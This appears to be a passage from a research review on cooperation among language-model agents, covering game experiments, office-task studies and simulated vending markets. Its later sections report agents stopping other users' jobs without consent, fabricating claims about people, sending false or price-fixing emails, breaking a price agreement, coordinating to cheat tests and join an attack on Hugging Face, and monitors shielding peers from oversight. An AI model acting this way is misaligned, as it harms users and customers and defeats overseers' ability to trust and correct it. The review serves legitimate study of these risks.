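A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it predicts what the partner will do in this game. Some models cooperate even when it doesn't, so anyone who could invent a score could exploit them. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and random coin tosses. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score reflected only chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Three of the original nine models cooperated even after reading that a score existed but was unavailable.

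The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had the models play with those scores. When the score was the rate of agreement on moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73 points, or 0.73 on the scale from universal defection to full cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation, but they compare it with mediation's average over four games, and similarity was tested here only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored higher, at 0.77 to 0.84, though with a partly different set of models.

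The result also depended on how similarity was measured. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models often gave different answers. When the similarity score was based on agreement between those answers, the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points. In another version, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity itself, without seeing its own answers. Although the models were no more alike than before, these estimates were much higher, and the average payoff rose to 1.62 points.

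## From stylised games to agents at work

Nearly all the results so far come from games played for points. Someone who puts an agent in charge of a calendar or a budget needs to know whether a model that cooperates for points will also cooperate at work. Economists have tested whether people who cooperate in games also cooperate outside them, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Do games predict what people do?

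Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, brought 363 people to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the first day, they answered questions about past good deeds, such as giving money to strangers. On the second, they played seven one-off games for real money, including a public goods game and a trust game. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in cash and, on their way out, encountered one of five staged situations. An assistant asked for help with two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

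The researchers calculated 48 correlations between eight decisions from the games and behaviour in each situation, as well as all the donations pooled. Only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The game decisions were slightly better predictors of past good deeds, with three of the eight showing a link, but none of the correlations was above 0.2. People were fairly consistent from one game to another, and two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, so the games seem to have measured something stable about how people play games.

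The experiment could have missed weak links. Each person faced only one situation, so each situation had between 44 and 73 participants. In a sample of 50, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. With the boxes, 88 per cent of people helped, which left little variation to explain. When the same researchers later pooled the results of other studies, they did find a link, with an average correlation of 0.14 (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*). At that strength, behaviour in a game accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour outside it.

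Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to make a game better at predicting how people behave outside the laboratory. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum, here about €5, to give away. A few days later, the participants met a charity collector in a university square. The correlation between what they gave in the game and what they gave in the square was 0.21 when the game's recipient was another participant, and it hardly changed when the recipient was a charity. It rose by 0.40 when participants first had to earn the money, and reached 0.65 when they also had to hand their coins to a collector at the laboratory door.

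By then the game was almost a charity collection, so the high correlation is less surprising than it looks. The added realism did not help predict who would follow up an email about volunteering. Games adapted to local life also matched real cooperation in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, whereas earlier studies using standard anonymous games had found little correspondence in small societies.

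If models are like people in this respect, a test should copy the job it is meant to predict. Models may depend on context even more than people do, since mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma nearly disappeared when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories. The link between behaviour in a test and behaviour on the job is also harder to measure for models, because a study can recruit hundreds of people but has perhaps 15 models to compare, several of them from the same company.

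### When the model already knows the game

Few participants in laboratory experiments have studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a language model has probably read about it many times and may repeat the textbook answer without working through the payoffs in the prompt. Recognising the game is not a fault in itself, since an economist would recognise it too. But a model that relies on recognition may behave differently at work, where situations seldom look like the textbook.

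One way to test for this is to keep the game's payoffs and change everything else. Research cited in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that this can greatly change a model's strategy, but a new story may also give the model new reasons to cooperate.

The other way to check for memorised answers is to alter the payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Han and colleagues did later. But this doesn't change the best action, so a model that repeats the textbook answer would still pass.

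A stricter alteration changes the best action. Suppose the experimenter starts with the usual payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 and changes them to 3 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector against 1 for the cooperator. The prompt looks nearly the same, but cooperating now earns a point more whatever the partner does. For a model told to maximise its points in a single round, the pair of games separates three kinds of player:

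| Player | Original payoffs | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recites "defect" | Right | Wrong |
| Always cooperates | Wrong | Right |
| Works out the payoffs | Right | Right |

Guo and colleagues went further with their orchard and river games, whose hidden rules have too many versions for any model to have memorised. The drawback is that a low score may reflect slow learning rather than selfishness.

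Researchers can also ask a model about the rules before they interpret its play. If it answers wrongly, a cooperative move may be an accident. Correct answers are less informative, because a model may not act on what it knows. In Huynh and colleagues' study, three models mostly knew which plan earned more but kept paying the same amount regardless.

An even more basic check is whether the model made a move at all. Models with hidden reasoning are a particular risk because they can use up their token allowance without any visible sign. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first release after a review of the raw replies. The corrected release covers 1,855 games and marks which moves are valid.

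### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents on tasks that resemble office work. Their 77 scenarios fall into four settings, each with too little of something:

- **Compute budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. The users mention deadlines and consequences but never put a value on a job.
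- **Codebase.** Four programmers want their fixes merged into shared code before a release, and there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need a place in a full calendar. An agent has to move somebody's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person.
- **Personal assistants.** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a trip booking. One of them makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

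The researchers compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams had a channel for messages and others did not. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models. This table gives the results for two of them, as a percentage of the best possible outcome in the first two settings. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one:

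| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with channel | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Codebase | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams that could talk, and silent teams rarely honoured it. Silent teams' scores on the compute budget also fell to 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5.

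In the clinic, however, silent Opus 5 teams did better than talking ones, 81.0 to 69.5 per cent in comparable runs. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. The clinic teams had more trouble when a patient's details arrived over several calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded in 56.9 per cent of those cases and its coordinator in 92.6 per cent. When each patient gave all the details at once, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

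Paliskara and colleagues then examined what the teams did wrong and found that many agents never acted. As compute teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams' lower scores were also associated with late starts and especially with tokens used on work that was never finished. In the clinic, Sonnet 5's agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice, while Opus 5's tended to book them for a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

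Other agents overrode their peers. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. In 65 to 77 per cent of the personal assistants' team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request.

In 58 per cent of Opus 5 team runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 team runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that nothing in its information supported. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its labels against human judgement. The main scores don't have this weakness, because they come directly from the logs.

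### Conflict or poor coordination?

A coordinator faces the same shortage and the same competing requests as a team, so the users' conflicting wishes can't explain the gap by themselves. The coordinator differs in that it sees every request and has no single user to favour. To find out which matters, the researchers left each user with a separate agent and changed what the agents knew or who was responsible:

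- In the codebase setting, teams reached 97 per cent of the best outcome when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last fix. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead.
- A lead with no jobs of its own, told to rank the work by value, brought compute teams of four and eight above the coordinator. Teams of sixteen improved but did not catch up.
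- In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking and acting on information raised success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 for Sonnet 5. The coordinators' lower figures come from runs without these instructions, so this comparison favours the teams.
- Personal assistants could place an order before reading their messages. Almost every special request reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent for simply running them again.

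The stalling and the missed messages therefore look like poor coordination. They also show that a payoff table leaves out timing. In most of the games with messages, every player reads them before moving, but an assistant can read them too late.

Overriding is closer to a real conflict, because the user whose job is stopped loses something that another user may gain. But compute runs with overriding usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The agents that stopped their peers' jobs may have been setting priorities that nobody else would set, without asking. A group score rewards this, though the user whose job was left unfinished would probably object. The fabricated claims don't clearly fit either explanation, because the study doesn't establish whether they were mistakes or attempts to get a better deal.

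We can measure each kind of failure in the setup that Ezaki and colleagues studied, which had nine jobs and two servers. Agents that cared only about their own job, and knew the capacities and the number of competitors, would be in equilibrium if each chose the larger server with probability 0.81. They would then finish 7.29 jobs on average, only about a tenth of a job fewer than the best that identical agents can achieve by choosing independently. Most of the real groups finished six, losing another 1.3 jobs to poor coordination.

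Removing the conflict doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents lose nothing by helping others and are instructed to help, but among the eight models tested, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. The researchers had a program take over either the requests for information or the replies to them. Several models that had performed poorly did nearly perfectly once the program sent the replies, so they knew what to ask for but had been withholding information that others needed.

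### Agents that run shops

In a market, the agents' interests conflict by design. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Usually, four agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock and sets prices. The agents can email one another and transfer money or goods, and each is scored on its own profit. The instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or price-fixing.

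Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (Bansal et al., 2025) is a related test. Li and colleagues explain that its assistant and service agents complete separate transactions, and that it scores the results for welfare, manipulation and bias. The Arena adds rivals that deal with each other for a whole year and can run out of stock.

Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models, using a language model to classify the emails and a program to check their factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide the market. Every run included misaligned emails. About 65 per cent of them were false claims and about 21 per cent were collusion, or roughly 70 emails, which is less than 3 per cent of the total.

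Many of the false claims may have been bookkeeping errors. Most were about past payments or deliveries, and the agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims with their banking tool. The main judge found no stated intention to mislead in the 131 false-claim emails that had a reasoning summary. This is weak evidence that the agents didn't intend to mislead, because a summary can leave out such an intention.

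Some of the patterns match those in repeated games, but others don't. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, much as players in the Prisoner's Dilemma respond to defection by defecting. But the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10 per cent with every 30 simulated days, whereas theory and human experiments suggest that bad behaviour increases as a known end approaches. Affonso also found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation in games, but in the Arena, models from the same company differed from each other far more than the companies' averages did.

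The most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the few whose misaligned emails consisted largely of explicit proposals to fix prices. In one email to a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro, it suggested charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water to "keep margins healthy for everyone". A single model can't establish a link between cooperativeness and price fixing, but a readiness to look for agreement could produce both.

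### When cooperation does harm

In a later round of the Arena, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and emailed under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 for a drink. Reece (2026), drawing on TechCrunch's account, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. If the models were evaluated by cooperation rate, Sol would count as the defector and the other two as cooperators, although customers benefit when sellers undercut one another.

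A small market shows how much can be at stake for the buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tells models that set prices that the share of customers who buy from seller i is

q<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>(a − p<sub>i</sub>)/μ</sup> / (e<sup>(a − p<sub>1</sub>)/μ</sup> + e<sup>(a − p<sub>2</sub>)/μ</sup> + e<sup>a<sub>0</sub>/μ</sup>)

Here p is a price, a is how much customers value the product, a<sub>0</sub> is the value of buying nothing, and a smaller μ means that customers react more strongly to price. Suppose that a = 2, a<sub>0</sub> = 0, μ = 0.25, each item costs the seller 1, and there are 1,000 customers. If the sellers can charge 1.90 or 1.50, their profits are:

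| | B charges 1.90 | B charges 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.90** | 337, 337 | 136, 374 |
| **A charges 1.50** | 374, 136 | 234, 234 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative action. If both sellers cooperate, their joint profit rises from 468 to 674, but the customers' gain (the value they get beyond what they pay) falls from 690 to 346. The total for sellers and customers together drops from 1,158 to 1,020, so mutual cooperation is the social optimum only if the customers' gain is left out of the total.

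Language models can reach such prices without being asked to collude. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could talk to each other set prices over several rounds. In one experiment, an agent would raise its price and the others would follow. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the start. Their prompts mentioned neither collusion nor cooperation. The danger may be smaller in real markets because, as Li and colleagues note, other research has found that collusion weakens when agents differ from one another.

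The designer of a market therefore wants to prevent cooperation between sellers, whereas the designer of a shared lake wants its users to cooperate. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), on pricing programs that learn, also distinguishes cooperation between sellers, which is harmful, from settings where one might design agents to cooperate.

Agents can also cooperate against the interests of the people who run them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR, examines an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat on their tests, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own task to gather information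 for the group. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) describes a case in which one agent questioned whether this was worthwhile and the others persuaded it to carry out an experiment that would effectively end its run.

This is cooperation under the definition used in games, because the agent accepts a loss to help the group. The loss may have been small, however, because many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and some of those that took risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances. In the i24NEWS report, Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses to explain the behaviour: training that makes models agreeable, the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards a group's results.

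Cooperation between agents is especially problematic when one is supposed to check the other. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that oversight fails if a monitoring model protects its peer by not reporting failures. Critics quoted in the article reply that the behaviour may be due more to the experiment's design.

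*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examines one possible source of such behaviour, a model's consideration for other models as beings it could benefit or harm. Of the five models tested in seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most of this regard, and both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured models of their own family. Such regard could help agents work together on useful tasks, but it could also make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether this regard contributed to the Hugging Face incident.
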